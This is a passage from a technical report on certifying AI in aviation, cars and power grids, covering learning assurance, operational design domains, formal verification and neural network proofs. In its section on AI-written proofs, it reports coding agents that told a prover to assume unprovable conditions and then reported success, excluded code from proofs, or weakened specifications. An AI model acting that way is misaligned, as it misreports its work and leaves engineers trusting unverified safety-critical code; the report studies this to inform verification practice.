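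Much of DO-178C still applies. The loops are ordinary code, which engineers can review and keep under version control. A network can also be repeatable, although aviation specialists differ in how they describe this. *WG-114*, a page by the European standards group EUROCAE about its AI committee, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace told a panel that engineers freeze a network after training, so the same input always gives the same output (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Ford is right if the hardware also does its arithmetic in a fixed order. Testers can then reproduce a failure, but they still don't know what the network will do with an image it has never processed.

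### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its response learning assurance. Developers control the data, training and testing to find and correct errors in learning, much as they would with errors in code. EASA's concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, sets objectives for this work. The data and training steps form the lower V of the W-shaped process.

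Developers start by defining the operational design domain (ODD). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a list of parameters with their ranges and a description of how they affect one another. For example, an aircraft's permitted landing speeds depend on the weather. The ranges can be fairly obvious, but the relationships are often almost impossible to write down in advance.

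The ODD determines what data the developers need. If a car must detect pedestrians on rainy nights, a data requirement might specify 5,000 separate encounters in those conditions, from at least 20 districts, each labelled by two people. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation told the same panel as Ford that proving the data cover all the weather, lighting and geometry is hard but manageable. Label quality also limits what a test can show. If labellers overlooked one pedestrian in 100, testers could not confirm a miss rate of one in 33,000 without rechecking the images, because the detector might have missed the same people.

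Next, developers divide the data into three sets. They train the network on one, use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set for the final measurement. They should divide the data by encounter or journey instead of by image. Successive images are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The network would then score well on pedestrians who also appeared in its training images.

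Training takes place on the ground. Developers record the data, code and settings behind each version of the network so that an investigator can work out how an error arose. EASA requires them to qualify the training tools only if they want credit for the training process. Otherwise, they rely on checks of the finished network.

One of those checks measures generalisation, which is how well the network handles new inputs from its ODD. The 3/*p* rule applies to encounters as well as hours. If the invented car may miss at most one pedestrian in 33,000, its testers would need about 100,000 independent encounters without a miss. Data on this scale are hard to get. Evans reports that Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train a system that spots other aircraft. Even if the company had kept them all for testing and the system had missed none, the 95% upper limit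 on its miss rate would have been about one in 5,700.

If the test does find errors, developers can use Hoeffding's inequality. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is no higher than

measured error rate + √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*).

For 10,000 independent encounters, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so a detector that misses 2% in testing misses at most about 3.2% in use. EASA asks for quantified limits of this kind. The limits hold only if the test encounters are a random sample of real operation, and they do not cover conditions missing from the test set.

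Developers also test robustness by adding noise, blur or glare to the input and checking that the output does not change much. These tests can cover only some of the possible changes, but a mathematical proof can sometimes cover every change within a small range.

The final check compares the trained network with the version installed in the aircraft. Developers usually train a network on large computers, then compress it to run on a small one. If they store weights between −1 and 1 in eight bits, each weight can be off by up to 0.004. A neuron that adds 1,000 inputs of size one will then typically be off by about 0.07, and in the worst case by almost 4. In a car, such errors could push a faintly visible pedestrian below the detection threshold. Developers should therefore repeat the tests on the compressed network, running on the real hardware.

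EASA also wants developers to explain the network's outputs, for example with maps showing which parts of an image influenced a result. These maps are a weak substitute for traceability because each one covers only one image. Where developers cannot explain the outputs well enough, EASA expects extra safety measures.

### How far aviation has gone

EASA will initially accept learned components only at DAL C or below, and only if developers train them beforehand on labelled examples. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a learned component does not get a lower level simply because it is part of a larger system. Developers who want to pair a DAL C network with a DAL A monitor would therefore have to use the architecture to justify the network's lower level.

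EUROCAE and SAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write an international standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its first issue has the same limits: it covers networks that do not change in service, and developers cannot use it above DAL C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the committee, mentions about 1,800 comments from one ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Separate reports on use cases and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, are planned for mid-2027.

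Researchers have tried to show that existing rules can work for machine learning at low criticality levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a learned component can satisfy all the DO-178C objectives for DAL D. This is plausible because DAL D requires neither structural coverage nor tracing down to source code. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) extends the approach to DAL C for a system that reads airport signs using two networks of different designs. The second network's benefit is limited because separately trained networks often make the same mistakes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that standard methods have worked up to DAL C in selected cases but are insufficient above it.

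The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Its main example is a Collins Aerospace program that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Collins replaced a slow conventional calculation with a small neural network and classified the function as DAL D, because a pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its ODD, and the training data and process, along with test results. After more than a year of work, the two sides agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the fullest account, but one of them, Cofer, works for Collins.

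The agreement covers a method of showing compliance, not approval of a product. It also concerns an unusually easy case. The network replaced an existing calculation, so engineers could presumably work out the right answer for any input and generate as many test cases as they liked. Grid companies can do the same when they train a network to imitate power-flow calculations, but nobody can do it for pedestrian detection. The Collins method should therefore suit those grid tools better than a car's perception system.

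Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but no approval of a learned component for an airliner appears to have become public by autumn 2026.

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its replies (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A further proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

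In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Both additions matter outside aviation because the earlier guidance does not fit robotaxis, which have no driver, or grid controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a common approach in research. But the third issue is still a proposal, and the first issue of ED-324 will exclude reinforcement learning.

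### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA has a more basic objection to the draft standard. It thinks that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deliver. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics for which the FAA expects developers to set requirements and provide evidence:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected ones
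- behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- expected error in use
- confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the range of valid inputs

A grid company could apply most of this list to software it buys. For example, it might require that one faulty temperature reading change a demand forecast by no more than 100 megawatts. An engineer could test this without knowing how the supplier trained the model. This is useful because suppliers of commercial AI often keep their training data secret, and a buyer cannot follow most of EASA's process without that data.

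Tests of the finished model can miss gaps in its training data. If one team collected all the data in the same three cities, the test set has the same gaps as the training set, and the model will still score well. Records of how the data was collected could reveal the problem. The FAA's approach also works best at low assurance levels. A good simulator could provide the 300,000 failure-free hours needed to confirm the usual failure-rate limit for DAL C, but not the 3 billion needed for DAL A.

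The two sides may be closer than the dispute suggests. The committee's slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which concerns the finished model. The FAA is also exploring a more flexible framework called Overarching Properties, in which developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system delivers it, and that anything extra does no unacceptable harm. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply this framework to an AI system that lines an aircraft up with a runway.

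### What the road standards ask for

Carmakers have more published guidance on AI than aircraft makers do, but much of it is less prescriptive. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers analyse the known hazards, such as low sun on a wet road, and change the design or the ODD to deal with them. They then use road tests and simulation to look for unknown hazards until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

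ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to AI and comes closest to EASA's process. It gives datasets their own life cycle, in which engineers specify, design, collect, check and maintain the data much as they would a physical part. They also analyse how faults in the data could make the vehicle unsafe.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages, from deciding what the component must do to deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of a written safety argument. Developers must show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case covering the whole vehicle and lists many hazards that the developer must address or justify excluding. It does not set a numerical target or prescribe a training method. The ED-324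 committee drew on both AMLAS and UL 4600.

To test how much work such guidance leaves to the developer, Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and published a complete safety case for its learned component. They found that AMLAS and ISO 21448 give high-level guidance, and that developers must work out the details for each case. Their safety case covers a deliberately minimal ODD, much simpler than city driving.

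None of these documents has an equivalent of aviation's ceiling at DAL C. Even if the death of one pedestrian counted only as "hazardous", pedestrian detection would be DAL B, and EASA would not initially accept a learned component for it. Robotaxis that carry passengers already use learned perception to detect pedestrians. A robotaxi company that copies aviation's data controls is therefore applying them to a more critical task than aviation regulators consider them sufficient for.

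### What grid companies have to go on

Grid companies have much less guidance. NERC's white paper on AI is not a mandatory standard, and EPRI's framework was still being planned. One mandatory standard, TOP-010, requires operators to have procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data. This helps with the inputs to an AI tool in service but does not cover the data used to train it.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the electricity supply, and it requires high-risk systems to be trained on relevant and representative data. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the same part of the Act. Europe's electricity sector does not appear to have produced anything as detailed, so a grid company would have to adapt the aviation or road documents itself.

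### An ODD for a forecaster in extreme weather

Suppose a regional grid operator wants a neural network to forecast hourly demand a day ahead. Its engineers might begin with this ODD:

- one named region, with forecasts up to 24 hours ahead
- temperatures from −12 to 43 °C
- a weather forecast less than six hours old
- readings from at least 90% of the weather stations
- no deliberate power cuts in progress

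They then compare the ODD with ten years of hourly records (87,600 hours). All the figures in the table are invented. A bad forecast is one with an error large enough to use up the region's reserves. The fifth column shows the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of weeks or events with a bad forecast if the network makes none in testing. For *n* independent test events, this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

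| Conditions | Hours on record | Separate weeks or events | Kept for testing | Limit if no bad forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to 35 °C | 84,000 | 500 weeks | 100 | 3% | Use |
| Above 35 to 40 °C | 3,000 | 75 heatwaves | 15 | 18% | Use with extra reserves |
| Above 40 to 43 °C | 200 | 8 heatwaves | 3 | 63% | Advice only |
| −12 to below −5 °C, dry | 350 | 14 cold spells | 4 | 53% | Advice only |
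| −12 to below −5 °C, freezing rain | 50 | 2 ice storms | 1 | 95% | Exclude |
| Below −12 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Exclude |

The four dry cold spells in the test set contain about 100 hours, but they amount to only four tests because the hours within one cold spell share the same weather and much the same customer behaviour. If the engineers treated each hour as an independent test, 100 good forecasts would bring the limit down to 3%, which is much lower than four tests can justify.

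The table also shows why a separate range for each condition is not enough. The records contain plenty of freezing rain near 0 °C and 350 hours of dry cold, so each condition looks well covered, but freezing rain at the colder temperatures occurred in only two storms. The engineers should rewrite the ODD to exclude that combination.

They also need software that detects when the weather leaves the ODD. The method of Christensen and colleagues surrounds each recorded condition with a bell-shaped zone. A new condition *x* gets a score *α*ᵢ between 0 and 1 from each record, depending on how near it is, and the software combines the scores as

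*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂) … (1 − *α*ₙ).

If two nearby records give 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold that engineers set with separate data. A box of ranges would accept freezing rain at −11 °C, whereas this method would give it a low score if no record was close to it. Christensen and colleagues avoided neural networks for this task because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD. Their method shows where the data are, but engineers still have to test whether the forecasts are accurate there.

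Some of the most valuable records may understate demand. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, ERCOT ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to prevent a grid collapse. The meters recorded what customers received, which was far less than they wanted. A neural network trained on those readings could learn that demand falls in extreme cold. Engineers have to remove the affected hours or estimate the missing demand, and either way, they lose direct evidence about the conditions that matter most.

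Waiting for more data is slow because extreme cold is rare. A NERC standard on preparing power stations for winter defines extreme cold at a site from the coldest 0.2% of December, January and February hours since 2000. That is about four hours per winter, or 108 hours in 25 years, and a few storms may account for most of them. Records of older storms also become less useful as more homes install electric heating. Engineers can borrow records from colder regions or simulate storms, but they then have to show that customers would behave the same way.

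Declaring an ODD also protects a grid less than it protects a vehicle, because the grid has to keep running when the weather falls outside the ODD. The operator then needs a demand forecast even more than usual. The fallback might be a simpler statistical model, an experienced forecaster and a larger reserve of generation.

### Why an open road is harder to bound

A flight phase such as landing has fairly clear limits. Runways have standard markings, airliners usually descend at about three degrees, and pilots follow published visibility minimums. Controllers try to keep the runway clear. Engineers can describe most approaches by the aircraft's position, angles and speed, plus the light and weather, and then check whether their data cover the combinations. Unexpected objects can still appear at airports, and Durand described a Joby aircraft that stopped by itself for one on a taxiway.

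A city street has many more relevant conditions. If engineers list only ten, such as light, rain, road layout and the age of the nearest pedestrian, and give each one five values, there are almost 9.8 million combinations. They can cover every pair of values with a few dozen well-chosen tests, but those tests may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a child in dark clothing in the rain.

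Conditions missing from the list are a harder problem. Engineers can estimate how often new ones will appear with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and 200 of them are the only example of their type, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is about 200 ÷ 10,000, or 2%. At 50 unusual events a day, the fleet would find a new type about once a day. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it becomes less reliable when the fleet enters another city. It also does not measure how dangerous the new types will be.

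Robotaxi companies narrow the problem by choosing their streets and mapping them in advance. However, roadworks, a flooded lane or a police officer directing traffic can put a car outside its ODD even on its usual route. The car has to recognise this itself, often with the same learned perception that the ODD was supposed to protect.

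## Proving properties of the conventional software

Most of the software around a learned component is ordinary code. The operating system allocates memory and processor time, communications software carries measurements, and the monitor and fallback determine which commands reach a motor or a circuit breaker. A mistake in any of these can make the whole design fail. The race condition that silenced the alarms before the 2003 blackout was in this kind of code. Engineers can write exact requirements for much of this software, which makes formal verification possible. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property for every input the proof covers.

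### One small program, four kinds of proof

Suppose an AI controls a 20-megawatt grid battery through a rate limiter. Once a second, the limiter receives a requested power *r* in kilowatts, with negative numbers for charging. It also remembers its previous output *p*. Its new output *u* must stay between −20,000 and 20,000 and within 1,000 of *p*. The program has three steps:

1. Calculate *d* = *r* − *p*, and limit *d* to between −1,000 and 1,000.
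2. Calculate *u* = *p* + *d*.
3. Limit *u* to between −20,000 and 20,000.

If the numbers are 16 bits long, there are about 2.6 billion combinations of *r* and *p*. A computer could test them all, but one more 16-bit input would raise the total to 172 trillion, which would take over five years at a million tests a second.

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with ranges. Here *r* can be anything from −32,768 to 32,767 and *p* anything from −20,000 to 20,000, so *r* − *p* can reach 52,767, which does not fit in 16 bits, and the tool warns of an overflow. The warning is correct. If the battery is charging at full power and the AI requests full discharge, *r* − *p* is 40,000, which a 16-bit number typically stores as −25,536. The limiter treats this as a request to charge harder, so the battery keeps charging. Storing *d* in 32 bits fixes the error, and the tool can then confirm that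 *u* stays between −20,000 and 20,000. But simple ranges do not record how *u* depends on *p*, so the tool must allow for a difference of up to 40,000 between them and raises a false alarm about the rate of change.

Contract-based proof can settle that point. Engineers write a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and postconditions, which must be true when it ends. The precondition here is that *p* lies between −20,000 and 20,000, and the postconditions are the two limits on *u*. A tool works backwards from the postconditions to find what must be true at the start, and an automatic prover checks that the precondition guarantees it. The difficult case is when *p* + *d* exceeds 20,000 and step 3 cuts *u* to 20,000. The change is 20,000 − *p*, which is at least zero and less than *d*, so under 1,000. The same argument works at the lower limit.

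Model checking explores every state that a model can reach and gives the sequence of events that leads to any violation. Suppose the limiter sets *p* to 0 whenever it restarts. If engineers model power in steps of 1,000 kilowatts, the battery's output and the stored *p* each have 41 possible values, which makes 1,681 combinations. A model checker would quickly find that the AI can raise the output to 20,000 kilowatts over 20 seconds, after which a restart makes it fall by at least 19,000 kilowatts in one second. The contract does not rule out this drop because it compares *u* with the stored *p* rather than with the battery's actual output. The limiter should read the actual output when it starts. Larger models are harder to check because every new variable multiplies the number of states.

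In interactive theorem proving, a person guides the proof while software checks each step. Engineers could use it to prove the limiter correct for every battery size, or to prove that the output never changes by more than 1,000*n* kilowatts in *n* seconds. This is the most general method and usually the most laborious.

The contract is still incomplete. A limiter that ignored the AI and repeated its previous output forever would satisfy both postconditions, and so would the version with the overflow. Engineers need a third postcondition, that *u* must be the permitted value closest to *r*.

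### What proof replaces under DO-333

Aviation regulators accept such proofs under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) explains that developers may use proof in place of some tests, for both normal and abnormal inputs. Developers have a strong incentive to do this, because verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development.

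Code coverage has no meaning for a proof, so DO-333 replaces it with four activities.

| Activity | What developers must show | Example for the rate limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | They have proved each requirement and justified every assumption | *p* starts within its limits |
| Complete | The requirements define an output for every input | The third postcondition fills the gap |
| Data flow | No output depends on an input it shouldn't | *u* depends only on *r*, *p* and the fixed limits |
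| Extraneous code | No code is without a requirement | Reviewers look for unreachable code |

People do the last of these by review, because no practical tool finds all such code. Formal methods also cannot find every missing requirement. The model checker found the restart problem only because the engineers had included restarts in their model.

Developers usually prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. They must therefore show that the properties still hold after compilation. They also still test the complete program on the target computer, including its timing and its use of the hardware. For the battery, such tests could reveal that the limiter sends values in kilowatts to equipment that reads them as watts.

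### Flight software and aircraft separation

Airbus began moving formal tools from its research projects to its software teams in 2001. In its "unit proof", engineers write a contract for each function and a tool proves that the function meets it, which replaces hand-written tests. Airbus has used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Moy and Ledinot's paper, which has a co-author from Airbus, reports that unit proof took less effort than testing, mainly because engineers could easily repeat the proofs after a change.

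Airbus used Astrée, a tool based on abstract interpretation, to check for run-time errors such as overflow. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that it could analyse 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms. It achieved this only on the family of control programs for which its developers had specialised it. Souyris and Delmas add in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that engineers have to eliminate the remaining false alarms. A carmaker with less uniform code should expect more false alarms.

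Dassault combined the two methods on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of a few hundred properties, and contract-based proof dealt with the rest.

Unit proof seems to have cut Airbus's costs, but by less than the company hoped. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, puts verification at about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of detailed design and unit verification by 75%. On two medium-sized projects, engineers could use unit proof for about 90% of the code, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once people had supplied facts about each loop. Brahmi and colleagues expected a saving of 50% but had no firm measurements yet.

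Aircraft makers were already verifying their software well by testing, so proof has probably done more to cut their costs than to improve safety. Carmakers and grid companies that start with weaker testing may gain more in safety.

In 2015, César Muñoz and colleagues at NASA's Langley centre presented DAIDALUS, software that shows a drone's remote pilot which manoeuvres would keep the drone clear of other traffic. They verified its core algorithms with an interactive theorem prover. The proofs use exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them, so the team also compared the software's outputs with the proved model on test cases. In a related project, NASA and its partners studied the method aircraft use to compress the positions they broadcast. While attempting a proof, they found that the published requirements did not guarantee a correct position even with exact arithmetic.

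### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls access to memory and the processor, so a fault in it can affect every other program on the computer. The best-known kernel with proved properties is seL4, which is small enough for engineers to verify in full. It could stop a faulty AI program from overwriting the memory of a monitoring program on the same computer, although both would still fail if the computer did.

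According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C when the team finished the first proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was itself 200,000 lines long. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) breaks down the effort, including work after 2009.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
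| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the C code meets the specification | 11 |
| Later proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Later proof that the machine code matches the C code | 2 |

The kernel and its first proof cost about $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimated that a team with the same tools could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify.

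Early use and testing found 16 defects in seL4's C code, and verification found another 144. Most of the testing before verification consisted of student projects and work on another version, so more thorough testing might have found some of the 144. The later record is better evidence for verification. The project's own site reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code and assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

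The site lists the version that runs across several processor cores as unverified. Car computers usually have many cores, so a carmaker can't assume the proof covers the version it wants to use.

### Vehicles, trains and substations

NVIDIA, which makes computers for autonomous vehicles, announced in 2019 that it would rewrite some of its security-critical firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed to let developers prove properties of their code. It linked the change to ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. The proofs cover selected firmware, not the neural networks used to perceive the road. Most public accounts of the results come from NVIDIA or AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, so they are weaker evidence than seL4's published figures.

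SPARK lets developers choose how much to prove. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* describes five levels of assurance, based on experience at the engineering companies Altran UK and Thales. The third level, silver, rules out run-time errors and would catch the rate limiter's overflow. Gold adds proof of important properties, such as the rate limiter's two limits, and platinum covers its complete behaviour. A carmaker could require silver for most of its new control code and platinum only for the monitor.

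Railways have used proof on driverless vehicles for longer. Engineers used a technique called the B method to prove the safety-critical control software of Paris metro line 14, which opened in 1998. Trains on a closed track have requirements that engineers can write down, such as a minimum distance between trains.

Substation logic should also suit proof, because much of it consists of on-off conditions. For example, a disconnector links a piece of equipment to the live network, and an earthing switch connects it to the ground so that people can work on it. If both close, they cause a short circuit. The usual interlock checks that one is open before it lets the other close. A model checker would find the following failure:

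1. The control room orders the disconnector to close, and the interlock allows it because the earthing switch is open.
2. Before the disconnector has moved, someone at the substation orders the earthing switch to close.
3. The interlock allows this too, because the disconnector is still open.
4. Both devices close.

Engineers can prevent this by allowing only one device to move at a time. An AI that sends switching commands alongside human operators would make such overlaps more likely.

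Published proofs of relay or substation logic in service appear to be rare. The closest long-running work is in nuclear power stations, where VTT, a Finnish research institute, has used model checking on safety logic since 2008 and has found design errors.

A proof would not have prevented the unnecessary trip of the Sammis-Star line in 2003, because the relay operated according to its settings and the error was in the specification. Relays also calculate with continuously changing voltages and currents, which are harder to model than on-off conditions.

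### Hardware assumptions and large codebases

A proof about software assumes that the hardware behaves as modeled. The silent chip errors that affect neural networks can also make a proved limiter send a wrong command, so engineers still need redundant hardware. Timing also depends on the hardware. Airbus uses the tool aiT to calculate the longest time a program can take, but Souyris and colleagues note that aiT needs a model of the specific processor and its memory.

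Existing codebases are a bigger obstacle. The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines of code. Proving all of it correct would cost about $14 billion at seL4's cost per line, and probably more in practice because Linux's parts interact in more ways. Companies that already run their AI on Linux can instead move the monitor, switch and fallback to a small separate computer and prove that software correct. They then need to prove or test only that the link between the two computers cannot carry anything harmful.

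### Proofs written by AI

AI has recently become much better at writing proofs. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), earlier automatic systems proved between about 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. *RAIN* (2026) reports success rates above 90% on several sets of software theorems. General coding agents perform about as well. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, did slightly better than RAIN, but RAIN was cheaper to run.

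These tests make the task easier than it is in practice, because a person has already written the statement to prove. Many also leave out programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, where errors like the 2003 race condition occur. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) estimates that its method saves 71% of human proof effort, but the estimate comes from a simulation that gave the AI the opening lines of an expert's finished proof. In *Vero* (2026), agents wrote whole programs along with their proofs. When a proof stalled, they kept working on it instead of rewriting the program to make it easier to prove correct.

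Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. Their proof deals with shared memory directly. Building the framework and completing the proof took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is less than one person-year, compared with 20.5 person-years for the first proof of seL4, a kernel of similar size. They also proved properties of the machine code, so they did not have to trust the compiler. They found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the processor.

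The proof runs to 1.6 million lines. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to read them, but people still have to read the theorem. The theorem covers only what the system must never do, so a kernel that stopped responding would not violate it. In a fallback controller, failing to respond can be as dangerous as sending a wrong command. The theorem also does not rule out one program's data leaking to another. Agents wrote most of the proof, but two specialists in operating systems designed its overall structure, and their instructions were about three times as long as their paper.

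*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the clearest figures on human effort. AI agents wrote a collection of security software in SPARK, and the prover confirmed 49,280 conditions in it. One encryption module took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving in effort but calls the comparison illustrative only. For this module and most of the others, the proofs rule out run-time errors but do not show that the program computes the right result.

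Some of the software was wrong despite passing every proof. The agent swapped two fields in the calculation of a secret key, and nobody had specified their order. The mistake was discovered only when the program tried to exchange messages with OpenSSH, a widely used program that follows the same standard. The agent also cheated by telling the prover to assume some conditions it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof.

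*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) also found that agents tend to weaken what they have to prove. An agent that could not prove the battery's rate limit might add a precondition that *r* is always within 1,000 of *p*. The proof would then succeed even for a program that passed the AI's requests through unchanged. A reviewer could spot the added precondition by reading the contract, where it takes up one line, but it would not appear in the list of passed checks.

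AI has therefore removed much of the work of writing proofs, but not of deciding what to prove. The specifications for seL4 took half a person-year, compared with 11 for the proof that the code met them. If AI reduced the work on that proof by a factor of 20, it would take about 0.55 person-years, and specification would be nearly half of the remaining work. A kernel is also easier to specify than a vehicle's monitor. An AI agent could prove that a program correctly calculates either the 40-metre or the 13-metre following distance from the earlier example, but engineers would still have to decide how hard to assume each car can brake.

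## Proving properties of the neural network

A test shows what a neural network does with one input, so engineers need a proof to learn what it does with every input in a range, as they do for ordinary code. Researchers have built tools that construct these proofs from a network's weights. The tools now work well on small networks with a few inputs that engineers can describe in numbers, but they can prove much less about networks that detect pedestrians.

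### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that each lie between 0 and 1. Its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

Many networks use a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, bound propagation, carries ranges through the network one layer at a time:

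1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each difference lies between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU removes the negative part, so each term lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that *y* is at most 2, but not that it is at most 1. The ranges do not record that one difference is the negative of the other, so the method allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which cannot happen.

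Branching solves the problem by splitting it into cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second term is zero and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first term is zero and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is finished.

Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a common method that writes each value as a centre plus shared terms, so the tool can track which values move together. In the example, let *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Because *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2 and ReLU(−*z*) is at most (1 − *z*)/2. These two bounds add up to 1. But straight-line bounds like these are not always enough. For ReLU(*z*) − 2 ReLU(*z* − 0.5), they give an upper bound of 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5. The tool has to split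 on the sign of *z* to prove the maximum is 0.5.

A tool is sound if it never claims to have proved something false, and complete if it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. A tool that uses only ranges is sound but incomplete, because it leaves the true claim about *y* undecided. Adding branching makes it complete, because once the tool has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, only linear equations remain, which standard software can solve.

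Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids such growth in the worst case. Most real problems are easier, because good bounds settle many signs at once and many combinations are impossible. In the example above, the two differences can never both be positive. But a wide range of inputs leaves more signs undecided than a narrow one, so the difficulty depends on the property as well as the size of the network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks are usually sound but not complete.

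### Proofs for a collision-avoidance system

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

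Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still make mistakes between the tested points. Katz and colleagues built the Reluplex tool to rule out such mistakes and used it to check ten properties, six of which are listed in the table.

| Property | Networks with an outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
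| "Strong right" when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slower | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| No strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | Time ran out |
| After "weak left" and with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

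Across all ten properties, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and timed out on five queries. The work took about ten days of computing.

A counterexample shows that the network and the requirement disagree, but people have to decide which one is wrong. In the last case in the table, the network disagreed with the original ACAS Xu lookup table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the developers planned to retrain the network. But they accepted the behaviour of the 35 networks that broke the rule about distant aircraft. These networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

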